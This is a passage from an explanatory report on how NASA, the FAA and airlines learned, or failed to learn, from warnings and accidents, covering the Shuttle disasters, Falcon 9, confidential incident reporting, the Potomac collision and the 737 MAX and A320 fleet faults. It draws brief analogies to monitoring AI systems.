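At the review before the first of those flights, the tank's program manager argued that it was safe to fly because foam had not seriously damaged an orbiter in 112 flights. That record is still consistent with a risk of nearly 3% per flight, by the rule of three. It was also the wrong record to use, because only flights that lost a large piece of foam could show what such a piece would do. NASA then knew of four losses from the bipod ramp. Even if each loss had a 50% chance of destroying the Shuttle, there would be about a 6% chance that all four ended harmlessly.

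NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same ramp again. Investigators found that it had come off that ramp on 7 of the 72 flights with images good enough to tell, or about one in ten. It came off again on January 16, 2003, and struck Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Managers did not ask for images of the wing in orbit, despite their engineers' concerns.

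The investigators later had NASA work out whether anyone could have saved the crew. If managers had known by the seventh day that the damage was potentially catastrophic, a hurried launch might have got Atlantis to Columbia before the crew ran out of the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from their air. The rescue would have needed almost everything to go right. But because foam was thought to be harmless, nobody looked for a way to save the crew.

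### Why nobody stopped it

In *System Effects*, Vaughan compares the two accidents and asks why people who took safety seriously let these problems continue. One reason is that the warnings were hard to interpret as they came in. A flight with damage was often followed by several with little or none, so the latest repair seemed to have worked. Some incidents, such as the cold launch of 1985, seemed too unusual to recur. Foam strikes happened so often that they came to look like ordinary wear, and NASA budgeted for replacing tiles.

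Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that someone playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may kill, whereas NASA's managers sincerely believed the damage was minor. Telling people to be less reckless does little to prevent accidents if they already think they are being careful. The Board's agreement with Vaughan is not independent support for her theory, because she worked on its staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), largely wrote the chapter comparing the accidents.

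Vaughan also found that although everyone at NASA knew about both faults, the way the agency was organized hid how serious they were. She calls this "structural secrecy." Each launch went through four levels of review, but the upper levels relied on the project teams for their data and analysis. If a team had classified foam as a maintenance problem, the people above it had little basis for disagreeing.

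Confidential reporting helps most when workers know something that managers don't, which limits what it could have achieved here. After Challenger, NASA set up the NASA Safety Reporting System, a confidential channel for its employees and contractors. Whether or not anyone used it to report foam, managers already had photographs of the missing pieces and counts of damaged tiles. They needed someone with the authority and money to test whether foam could break a wing.

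The Rogers Commission had tried to create that authority by recommending an independent safety office with direct control over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that control, and local safety staff still got their funding from the programs they were checking. Other reforms took effect but weakened as budgets shrank and NASA handed more work to contractors. So the change Pike sees after Challenger was real but incomplete, and part of it had been lost by the time of the Columbia accident.

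### How dangerous the Shuttle really was

In an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Feynman also criticized how managers interpreted the O-ring damage. In one case gas had eroded a third of the way into a ring, and they described this as a safety factor of three. He compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it has not fallen, because its builders did not intend the beam to crack at all.

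Near the end of the program, NASA produced a much better estimate of the Shuttle's risk. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used a probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the chains of events that could destroy the vehicle, estimates the probability of each, and combines them. By then, the assessment reflected what NASA's engineers had learned from thirty years of flights, including two accidents. Hamlin calculated the risk at important points in the program, accounting for changes to the Shuttle.

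The paper, as cited by Orr (2015) in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, estimates a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew and vehicle on the first flight, and 1 in 90 by STS-133, two flights before the last. A newspaper report quoted by Pearlman (2011) in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. By either account, even the engineers had been too optimistic by a factor of about ten.

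The early figures may be somewhat high. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 10 per flight, NASA had only about an 8% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, but a model built after both accidents could also overweight the faults that caused them.

Hamlin found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, significantly only after major events such as the two disasters. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40% and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%. They also report that the risk rose by about 80% in the late 1990s, because NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam and the tank began to shed more of it.

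These numbers suggest that NASA did not learn only from the disasters. The two cuts together reduced the risk by a factor of about 2.6, but the risk fell ninefold, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 90, even though the Freon change raised it. Other improvements must therefore have reduced the risk about sixfold. Some of them may have come from the accident investigations, but NASA evidently learned more from its successful flights than two sudden drops in risk would imply.

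John Shannon, who managed the program in 2011, was partly right when he told the newspaper that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that a detailed assessment just before Challenger, without the knowledge gained from the two accidents, would have produced an estimate of roughly 1 in 50, about a fifth of the actual risk. But that estimate would still have been 2,000 times the managers' figure, and one early study had put the risk at 1 in 35.

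### Why so few lessons from so many warnings

The small number of flights is the simplest explanation. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to Hamlin's estimates and compared it with the early records of the Soviet Soyuz family and the American Atlas and Delta rockets. In all four programs, the chance of failure halved about every 40 flights. A smooth curve is hard to reconcile with Hamlin's steps, but both can fit because there are only about a dozen estimates. If the halving rate is roughly right, engineers learned about as much from each Shuttle flight as from each flight of the other rockets. Each halving would take more than four years at nine flights a year, and less than ten months at the planned 50.

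Other evidence suggests that new rockets can improve faster. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, found 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of US rockets from experienced developers. Failures clustered in the early flights, but after about ten flights they looked more or less random. The Shuttle made more than twice that many flights with no appreciable improvement. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of these "new" rockets were existing models with a different engine or upper stage, so their builders had already found some of the faults.

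Warnings were common in the Shuttle program. Debris damaged the orbiter on every flight, leaving an average of 143 marks on the tiles. NASA took the absence of failures as evidence that these warnings did not matter.

Schedule pressure made this easier. Before Columbia's last flight, managers were trying to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004 and had no time to spare. Yet NASA grounded the fleet, sometimes for months, when it found a fault that could clearly destroy a Shuttle, such as cracks in the fuel lines to the main engines. Pressure seems to have done the most harm when a problem was ambiguous, because nobody could justify a delay for something NASA had already classified as routine.

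The cost of each flight had a similar effect. Every Shuttle carried people and a payload that someone was waiting for, so NASA could not fly one mainly to see what would break. A failure was even more expensive. Recovering from Challenger took 32 months and cost the country about $12 billion, including a replacement orbiter. Between the accidents, the program's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA spent what it had on the problems it considered serious.

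NASA also put two astronauts on the first Shuttle to reach orbit, although it had flown earlier spacecraft without crews first. It had tested the engines, boosters, tank and orbiter separately and relied on calculations to show that they would work together. This was a weakness because in both accidents one part of the vehicle damaged another. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding reviewed 54 failures and other serious incidents, mostly in spaceflight, and identified too little testing of whole systems as a major root cause of launch failures.

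But a few test flights without a crew would probably not have prevented either accident. If each flight had a 1 in 10 chance of losing the vehicle, five flights would have had about a 41% chance of losing one, and the cause might have been a different fault from those behind the two accidents. The first shuttle flight, which carried astronauts, revealed the debris problem, but NASA kept flying.

The low number of flights therefore explains why the Shuttle had few disasters to learn from, but not why its operators misread the damage they saw on every flight. This weakens the comparison between AI and aviation, because a company with billions of conversations also sees far more odd but harmless behavior, which its staff can get used to, as Rehberger fears.

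### A rocket that flies often

Falcon 9, a partly reusable rocket built by the American company SpaceX, flies much more often than the Shuttle did. It first flew in 2010. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Falcon 9* counts 165 launches in 2025, more than the Shuttle made in thirty years. By late November 2026, Falcon 9 had launched 706 times, according to the launch-tracking page *Falcon 9*.

In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that rockets of every type and nation failed on 2% to 5% of launches. Falcon 9 has failed much less often. Wikipedia's *List of Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy launches* counted 630 launches up to March 22, 2026, including those of Falcon Heavy, a larger version. Two failed in flight, in 2015 and 2024, and one was a partial failure. Another rocket exploded on the pad in 2016 before launch. The failure rate is about 0.3% if only the two failures in flight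 count, and 0.6% with all four events. A rate of 2% to 5% would have meant 13 to 32 failures. The tracking page rounds the success rate for the 706 flights to 99%, so at most ten failed, or about 1.4%.

The 2003 range still looks about right for rockets in general. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, a log of orbital launches, lists 395 failures in 7,012 attempts since the start of the space age, or 5.6%. An incomplete count for 2025 has 6 failures in 176 attempts, or 3.4%.

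Falcon 9's record supports the idea that frequent flights help, but it cannot isolate their effect because SpaceX had other advantages. It launched Falcon 9 more than 80 times before the rocket first carried astronauts, in 2020. Many flights carry the company's own Starlink satellites, so a failure can destroy only replaceable hardware. Falcon 9 was flying again about two weeks after the 2024 failure. The record clearly weakens only one explanation, schedule pressure, because SpaceX has made its rocket more reliable while under the pressure of launching every two or three days.

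The difference in reliability between Falcon 9 and the Shuttle is also less certain than it looks. Launch statistics usually count a rocket as successful if it reaches orbit, and by that measure the Shuttle failed once in 135 flights, or 0.7%. Counting Columbia, which suffered its fatal damage during launch, raises the rate to 1.5%. Even then, if the two vehicles had been equally reliable, the Shuttle would have had at least two of the vehicles' four combined failures about one time in seven by chance.

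Frequent flights have not made Falcon 9 as safe as an airliner. Even in a year with five fatal airline crashes, a Falcon 9 launch would be more than 20,000 times as likely to fail as an airline flight would be to crash fatally.

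## Airline accident records and confidential reporting

Even the first commercial jets were much safer than rockets. In 1959, which most people count as the start of the jet age, a jet flight was roughly 100 times less likely to end in a fatal accident than a Falcon 9 launch is to fail today. The jet accident rate was still very high by modern standards, at more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* reports that it had fallen below five per million by 1969. The 1959 figure is imprecise because few jets were flying yet, but nobody disputes that the rate fell.

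### Sixty-seven years of jet accidents

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three fatal accidents in 33.1 million departures in 2025, or 0.09 per million. At the 1959 rate, that many departures would have produced about 1,160 fatal accidents, or three a day. Boeing's list omits the year's deadliest crash, Air India Flight 171, because officials had not yet categorized its cause. Including it raises the rate to 0.12 per million.

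Other organizations count differently. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted eight fatal accidents in the year's 38.7 million flights, or 0.21 per million (IATA, 2026). Its count includes propeller planes with turbine engines, which had half of those accidents. The United Nations' aviation agency counted four, or 0.11 per million, according to Human Progress's *Global Airline Safety Improved as Accident Rates Fell in 2025*. With so few accidents, one bad month can change a year's rate, so five-year averages are a better guide. By IATA's figures, airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

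Passengers may care more about their own chance of dying. In 2024, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated the worldwide risk each time someone boards a flight. MIT News's *Study: Flying Keeps Getting Safer* gives their results:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
| --- | --- |
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
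| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk of airline flight has halved about once a decade. The Shuttle improved at a similar pace. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that its chance of failure halved about every 40 flights, which took NASA about nine years. At today's rate, airlines make more than 300 million flights in a decade. The comparison is a little unfair to airlines, because they had already removed the common faults and rare ones take longer to find. But it suggests that a huge number of flights does not by itself make learning fast. Investigators still need months or years to explain an accident, and airlines need years to retrain crews and replace equipment.

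Many people died while the industry learned. Boeing counts 30,434 people killed aboard commercial jets since 1959 and another 1,282 killed on the ground or in other aircraft. These figures exclude Air India 171 and aircraft built in the Soviet Union, its successor states and China. Together they are about a sixth of Higgins's figure of 185,000 deaths in all of civil aviation. Only 1,115 of the deaths aboard came in the last ten years, nearly a third of them in two crashes of one new model, the Boeing 737 MAX. No single accident killed more than the 583 people who died when two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977.

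### A warning that reached one airline's pilots

On the morning of December 1, 1974, heavy snow stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and TWA Flight 514 diverted to Dulles, west of the city. The Boeing 727 was still 44 miles away when a controller cleared it for the approach. The captain studied the chart and concluded that the crew could descend to 1,800 feet.

That altitude was safe only closer to the airport. The chart's map gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the stretch they were flying, but the side view of the descent did not cover it. The captain noticed this minimum on the way down and decided that the clearance overrode it. The plane hit a mountain about 25 miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people aboard.

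*Boeing 727-231*, by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, describes the misunderstanding behind the crash. The pilots thought a controller was watching them on radar and would give them an altitude limit if they needed one. The controller thought the pilots were navigating for themselves and were therefore responsible for avoiding the ground.

About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The airline, which NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) identifies as United, had recently started an anonymous reporting program, so it heard about the incident and warned its own pilots. In its report on the 1974 crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, called it "most unfortunate" that the incident had not been openly reported and investigated.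 The NTSB thought that doing so might have spread the warning in time.

The FAA had been warned before the crash of Flight 514, though people often tell the story as one of information that never left one company. According to NASA's account, someone notified the FAA of the United incident. The US Air Force and TWA had also told the agency that pilots might take "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend. FAA officials testified that they had not known of any possible misunderstanding. The NTSB rejected this, and listed as a contributing factor that the FAA had known of the confusion for several years without resolving it. A national reporting system might have saved Flight 514 by warning its crew directly, but the FAA already had enough information to fix the wording.

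### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA started a national reporting program in the spring of 1975, and at first it collected the reports itself. It acknowledged in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) that many incidents went unreported because people feared punishment. It promised not to discipline anyone involved in an incident reported within five days, except in cases such as gross negligence or an accident, and to protect names on request as far as the law allowed. But pilots still had to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses.

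In August 1975 the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA had experts on human error in flying and no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on April 15, 1976, with the FAA paying for it and NASA running it.

Anyone can file a report, but just over half of the 8,846 that NASA received in February 2026 came from airline and air taxi pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Private and other general aviation pilots filed 1,418 and flight attendants 1,302, while controllers, mechanics and dispatchers each accounted for fewer than 300. NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, about four times as many as in March 1996, and has received over 2.3 million in all.

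The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they pass it on with the names attached, because the promise of confidentiality covers neither. Otherwise they can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else that might identify the people involved. The FAA's current rules, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), state that nobody's confidentiality has been breached under NASA's management.

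The receipt is valuable because it comes with limited immunity. The FAA can't use the report against a pilot, but it may learn of the same mistake from radar records or a controller. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license if the pilot reported the mistake to NASA within ten days, did not make it deliberately, and has no other violation on record from the past five years. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents, or mistakes that show a pilot is unqualified. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude therefore has a good reason to file a report that evening, before anyone asks about it.

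*Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out that near misses also have the advantage of rarely creating legal liability, so the people involved can usually be franker than they could after a crash. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how often something happens, because people are more likely to report a mistake if they think someone saw it.

If a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, NASA sends an alert to an organization with the authority to fix it. One alert in 1996 concerned confusing taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana. NASA can't order the recipient to act, though many respond. In the system's first quarter, NASA sent 130 alerts and got replies to 108 of them, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*.

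NASA received only 1,464 reports in that quarter and issued about one alert for every 11 reports. In February 2026 it issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports. The number of alerts per month has hardly changed in fifty years, although NASA now receives about 18 times as many reports. Perhaps most of the extra reports describe hazards that everyone already knows about, or NASA's analysts can only follow up a limited number.

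NASA puts selected reports from its Aviation Safety Reporting System into a public database and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, so that pilots can learn from each other's mistakes. Railroads, hospitals and fire departments have copied the system, and people have proposed versions of it for AI.

### Investigators, flight recorders and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Airlines also find faults through accident investigations. When a plane crashes in the US, the NTSB investigates. It is independent of the FAA, so it can blame the regulator, as it did after TWA 514, but it can't make anyone follow its advice. Many other countries don't complete their accident reports as international rules require. IATA found that governments had done so for only 63% of accidents from 2019 to 2023. In Africa, which has the highest accident rate, the figure was 19%.

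Airlines' routine analysis of flight recordings also catches mistakes that the crew did not notice or chose not to report. Many US airlines have their own reporting programs. In *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, NASA explains that the FAA gives pilots who use these programs limited immunity, much as it does for pilots who report to NASA.

The members of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team use this information to agree on changes, such as better training or new warning equipment, and adopt them voluntarily. The FAA and the team have long cited an 83% fall in the risk of dying on a US airline between 1998 and 2008. They usually attribute part of the fall to new aircraft and regulations.

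Independent figures also show a large improvement. In the late 1990s the FAA aimed to cut the fatality rate on scheduled airline flights in the US by 80% from its 1994–96 level by 2007. According to slides by Barnett, hosted by the university research group NEXTOR (2019), the risk of death per flight fell by 95%, from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–96 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–15.

But 1994–96 was an unusually bad period to start from. *Airline Safety: The Last Decade* gives a risk of about 1 in 11 million for established US airlines in 1977–86, roughly a quarter of the 1994–96 risk. Measured from 1977–86, the improvement is about 80% over thirty years, which is still impressive but much slower. The comparison is rough because the two figures do not cover quite the same airlines. Still, some of the fall after 1996 was probably a return to normal after a few bad years, and would have happened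 whatever the team did.

### How much credit reporting deserves

The jet accident rate fell most steeply before the reporting system existed, dropping at least sevenfold between 1959 and 1969. But US airlines seem to have improved faster after the system opened. The risk on established airlines fell by a factor of about 2.5 from the early 1960s to the early 1970s, then by a further factor of four by 1977–86.

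Reporting alone can't be credited for this, because the crash of TWA 514 led to several other changes at about the same time. The most important was the ground proximity warning system, which measures the plane's height above the terrain and sounds a warning if the ground is getting close too quickly. The FAA required it on all airliners by December 1975, four months before NASA's reporting system opened. The FAA also told controllers to include altitude limits in approach clearances and gave them an alarm for planes flying at the wrong height.

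According to the FAA, this warning system and its improved successor helped cut crashes into terrain from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. That reduction, more than one crash per 3.6 million flights, is larger than today's entire fatal accident rate. Airbus's *Fatal Accidents* likewise credits the technology in each new generation of aircraft, although Airbus has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells new aircraft.

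Technology can't be the whole explanation, because airlines with access to similar aircraft have very different records. After the US deregulated its airlines in 1978, the new jet carriers had twelve times the death risk per flight of the established ones. Barnett and Reig Torra found that passengers in the worst-performing group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best. Some of the gap comes from older planes and poorly equipped airports, but much of it probably comes from training, maintenance and government oversight. Airlines in the worst-performing countries can also read NASA's newsletter, but published lessons help only airlines with the money and staff to apply them.

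Reporting also works partly by identifying problems that new technology and training then solve, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. NASA says its reports helped bring about several changes, including crew resource management, which teaches captains to listen and junior crew to speak up, and the system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft.

NASA said in 1996 that the reporting system had saved lives "without any doubt", and in 2026 that the number of accidents prevented was unknowable. Both statements could be right. The accident record does not show how much of the improvement came from reporting, though statistical studies of individual airlines offer more direct evidence.

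The strongest argument for reporting may be that it reveals hazards too new to have caused many accidents. For example, IATA's shared incident data contained almost three times as many reports of false GPS signals in 2025 as in 2023. Some of that rise may reflect pilots learning to recognize the problem, but the reports let airlines learn about it without waiting for a crash.

### The warnings over Washington

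Until 2025, a helicopter route ran along the Potomac River beneath the path of airliners landing on runway 33 at Washington's Reagan National Airport. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet passed about 75 feet below a landing airliner if it kept to the east bank, and closer if it drifted toward the middle of the river. On the night of January 29 that year, an Army Black Hawk with three people aboard was flying this route when an American Airlines flight with 64 aboard turned toward the runway. They collided at about 278 feet, and everyone on both aircraft died.

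*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, by NTSB chair Homendy (2026), describes how one protection after another failed. The helicopter's instructor pilot told the controller twice that the crew had the airliner in sight, and took responsibility for avoiding it. Poor radio reception had kept the crew from hearing that the airliner was circling to a different runway. Later the controller told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter was pressing a microphone switch, which blocked most of the instruction.

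The controller was handling up to 12 aircraft because a supervisor had combined two jobs, although there were enough staff to keep them separate. An alarm warned the controller of the conflict. But similar alarms had sounded during 18 of the tower's radio transmissions in the previous half hour, and earlier research had estimated that more than 80% of such alarms were nuisance alerts. The airliner's own system warned its pilots of traffic but was designed not to give them an escape maneuver so close to the ground.

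Pilots had come close to this accident many times. The investigators used FAA tracking data from January 2018 to February 2025 and found 4,067 occasions when an airplane came within 1,000 feet of a helicopter on this route or a connecting route. On 348 of them, the two were 500 feet apart or less.

*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that pilots near the airport received instructions from collision avoidance systems to climb or descend about 15 times a month. Almost half of the helicopters on the route exceeded its altitude limits at least once. Pilots and controllers also filed more than 18 reports a year about close calls between airplanes and helicopters. They complained of crowded airspace, radio problems, combined controller jobs and helicopters flying too high. Investigators later found all of these problems in the accident.

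The people who could have used this information either didn't have it or didn't act on it. The FAA's rules required annual reviews of helicopter routes, but the agency could not show that anyone had done them. It did not adopt a working group's proposals to make the route safer, and some of its staff feared retaliation if they raised safety problems. The Army did not analyze flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know how often they flew too high, and its safety system had no reports of near misses from the area.

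Close encounters between aircraft had no standard definition, and early estimates of their number conflicted. An AI company could easily have the same problem with its records of conversations.

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) summarizes the investigation, in which the board blamed failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management by both the FAA and the Army. The board made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Skores, a CNN reporter, quotes the board's conclusion about the cause, which includes the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review the data.

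By the rule of three, a record of about 4,000 close encounters without a collision is consistent with a collision rate as high as one in every 1,300 or so encounters, or about one collision every two years at that rate of encounters. This is only a rough limit, because the encounters were not equally dangerous. NASA's managers had relied on the same kind of evidence when they argued that foam was safe. The controllers had a problem similar to the Shuttle program's. Homendy notes that letting pilots keep themselves apart by sight had worked so often that controllers came to expect success, which made a failure harder to notice.

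The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the accident, and by March 14 it had removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts. It then looked for similar conflicts at US airports with helicopter routes, but left Reagan National out of that analysis. In January 2026 it told the NTSB that it had since studied the airport's helicopter traffic in depth, but it had not shared that study by the time the investigators completed their report.

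## Faults shared by a whole aircraft fleet

A fault in an aircraft's design endangers flights wherever airlines use that aircraft, because every copy has it, whereas the helicopter route along the Potomac endangered flights into one airport. Several aircraft can therefore fail from the same cause, which is called common-cause failure, so a large fleet is less reassuring than it looks.

If wear gives each aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 an independent 1% chance of a dangerous crack, about ten aircraft will have one, and the chance that 30 do is less than one in a million. If there is instead a 1% chance that the designers made a dangerous mistake, which every aircraft would share, the expected number of faulty aircraft is still ten, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. A safe record with one design is also weak evidence about the next design, so the record's effective sample size can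 be much smaller than its number of flights.

A computer and its backup on the same aircraft can also share faults. If 5% of the computer's failures come from a cause that also disables the backup, such as a software error, the backup can make total failure at most 20 times rarer than it would be with one computer, however reliable each computer is.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s. The engines changed how the plane handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

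The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. If that one wrongly read high, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An alert meant to show when the sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. These details come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA.

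On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. As with TWA 514, another crew had recently survived the same hazard, this time in the same aircraft the day before. That crew flew on without the autopilot, adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019). They reported the trouble, and mechanics worked on the plane, tested it and cleared it to fly.

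About a week after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots what to do if the tail moved by itself. At a hearing a year later, FAA Administrator Steve Dickson testified that the agency had not really known the root cause at the time. But in later written answers, he said that the FAA knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, and that when it issued the directive it had already decided Boeing would have to change the design.

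According to The Columbian, FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, and they began asking Boeing detailed questions only in January 2019. They also seem not to have known about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, although FAA guidance expected pilots to react within four. The pilot judged the outcome "catastrophic", and the House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

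### Fifteen crashes

In December 2018, FAA staff estimated what would happen if airlines kept flying the 737 MAX and Boeing never changed MCAS. They assumed that the fleet would eventually number 4,800 aircraft and that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. They still expected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's lifetime. The House committee gives that lifetime as 30 years, and Good Morning America as about 45. Over 30 years, the estimate means about one fatal crash every two years.

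The FAA made the estimate to set a deadline for the fix, which it expected by July 2019, so its decision depended on the risk until then. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years is about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, 400 aircraft flying for seven months would have had about a 2% chance of a crash. This is roughly comparable to the risk from all other causes combined, assuming recent accident rates and four flights a day per aircraft. Dickson later admitted that the analysis showed an unacceptable risk, but the FAA's decision is easier to understand when the risk is stated as a 2% chance of a crash rather than as 15 crashes.

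However, the 2% figure depended heavily on the assumption that 99% of crews would handle the fault. Two crews were known to have faced it, and one of them had crashed. If half of all crews failed instead of one in 100, the expected number of crashes would be 50 times higher, and the chance of at least one by July would be about 70%. Two crews are far too few to establish a rate, and the FAA hoped its directive would help later crews. But the simulator test was a good reason to doubt the 99% figure, and the people making the estimate apparently didn't have the test results.

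According to Aerospace America's report on the hearing, the FAA let the flights continue because it believed the emergency directive was enough. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee's staff that pilots were part of the system and that the agency relied on them to do certain things. In February 2019, Bahrami and other FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". The sensor fault may have been a one-off, but the software that turned it into a dive was on every 737 MAX. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the planes between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

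Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Within two days, regulators in China, Britain, Australia and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. The FAA said on the evening of March 12 that it had found "no systemic performance issues" and had no basis to ground it.

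The FAA was waiting for better data. According to AVweb's report on a later review by a government inspector general, the agency received preliminary flight data on March 11 but could not compare it properly with the data from Lion Air. Other information suggested that MCAS might not have been involved. FAA engineers had suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. According to The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*, managers did not review this estimate because it, too, lacked detailed flight data.

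In November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the fix to the 737 MAX's MCAS software might take about six weeks. The FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13, 2019 (Fortune, 2020), and lifted the order 20 months later, on November 18, 2020.

### The Airbus A320 recall

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancun to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the drop after four or five seconds, according to the French investigation agency's notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The plane lost only about 100 feet. Of the 124 people aboard, 22 suffered minor injuries, according to the investigators' account on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. The crew diverted to Tampa.

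Mechanics first replaced one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, which control surfaces on the tail and wings. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported that the plane was flying again within a week. But when Airbus examined the design of the flight control system, it found a possible problem in the computer's software. Thousands of other aircraft used the same software, so repairing one plane might not be enough.

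On November 28, Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed, and told airlines to act immediately. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, and the FAA issued emergency orders the same day. In the worst case, the tail's control surfaces could move without a command and break the aircraft, according to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which has since replaced the emergency order. Airlines had to replace the affected version of the flight-control computer, L104, with an earlier one, L103+, before an aircraft's next flight. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to take an aircraft where mechanics could do the work.

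About 6,000 of the roughly 11,300 aircraft in the A320 family were potentially affected. The National (2025) reported that about two-thirds of these needed only a return to earlier software, while hundreds might need new hardware and spend weeks on the ground. By December 1, three days after the warning, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed modification (Airbus, 2025), so airlines had dealt with more than 98% of them. *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025), a Reuters report published in Dawn, noted that the work went faster than expected.

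Software can make a computer vulnerable to radiation. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, the engineer Daniels (2026) explains that a single high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Daniels suspects this happens quite often at cruising altitude. Aircraft usually handle such errors by majority vote among several computing channels, since a particle normally hits only one. Software can add protection by keeping three copies of important data.

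Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check, without enough protection in the software to make up for this. If so, the particle strikes were independent, but every aircraft with L104 lacked the check. MCAS was similar in that the aircraft shared a fault but sensors failed on one aircraft at a time. Because the failures were separate, regulators had a chance to act after the first in each case. They would not have that chance if something triggered a shared fault in every copy at once, as a strong solar storm might do to many aircraft in flight.

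### Why the second response was faster

| | 737 MAX | A320 family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First serious event | 189 deaths | 22 minor injuries |
| Time until regulators stopped the affected aircraft | 135 days in the US, after a second crash | 29 days |
| Aircraft affected | 387 | about 6,000 |
| Time to return to service | 20 months in the US | three days or less for most |

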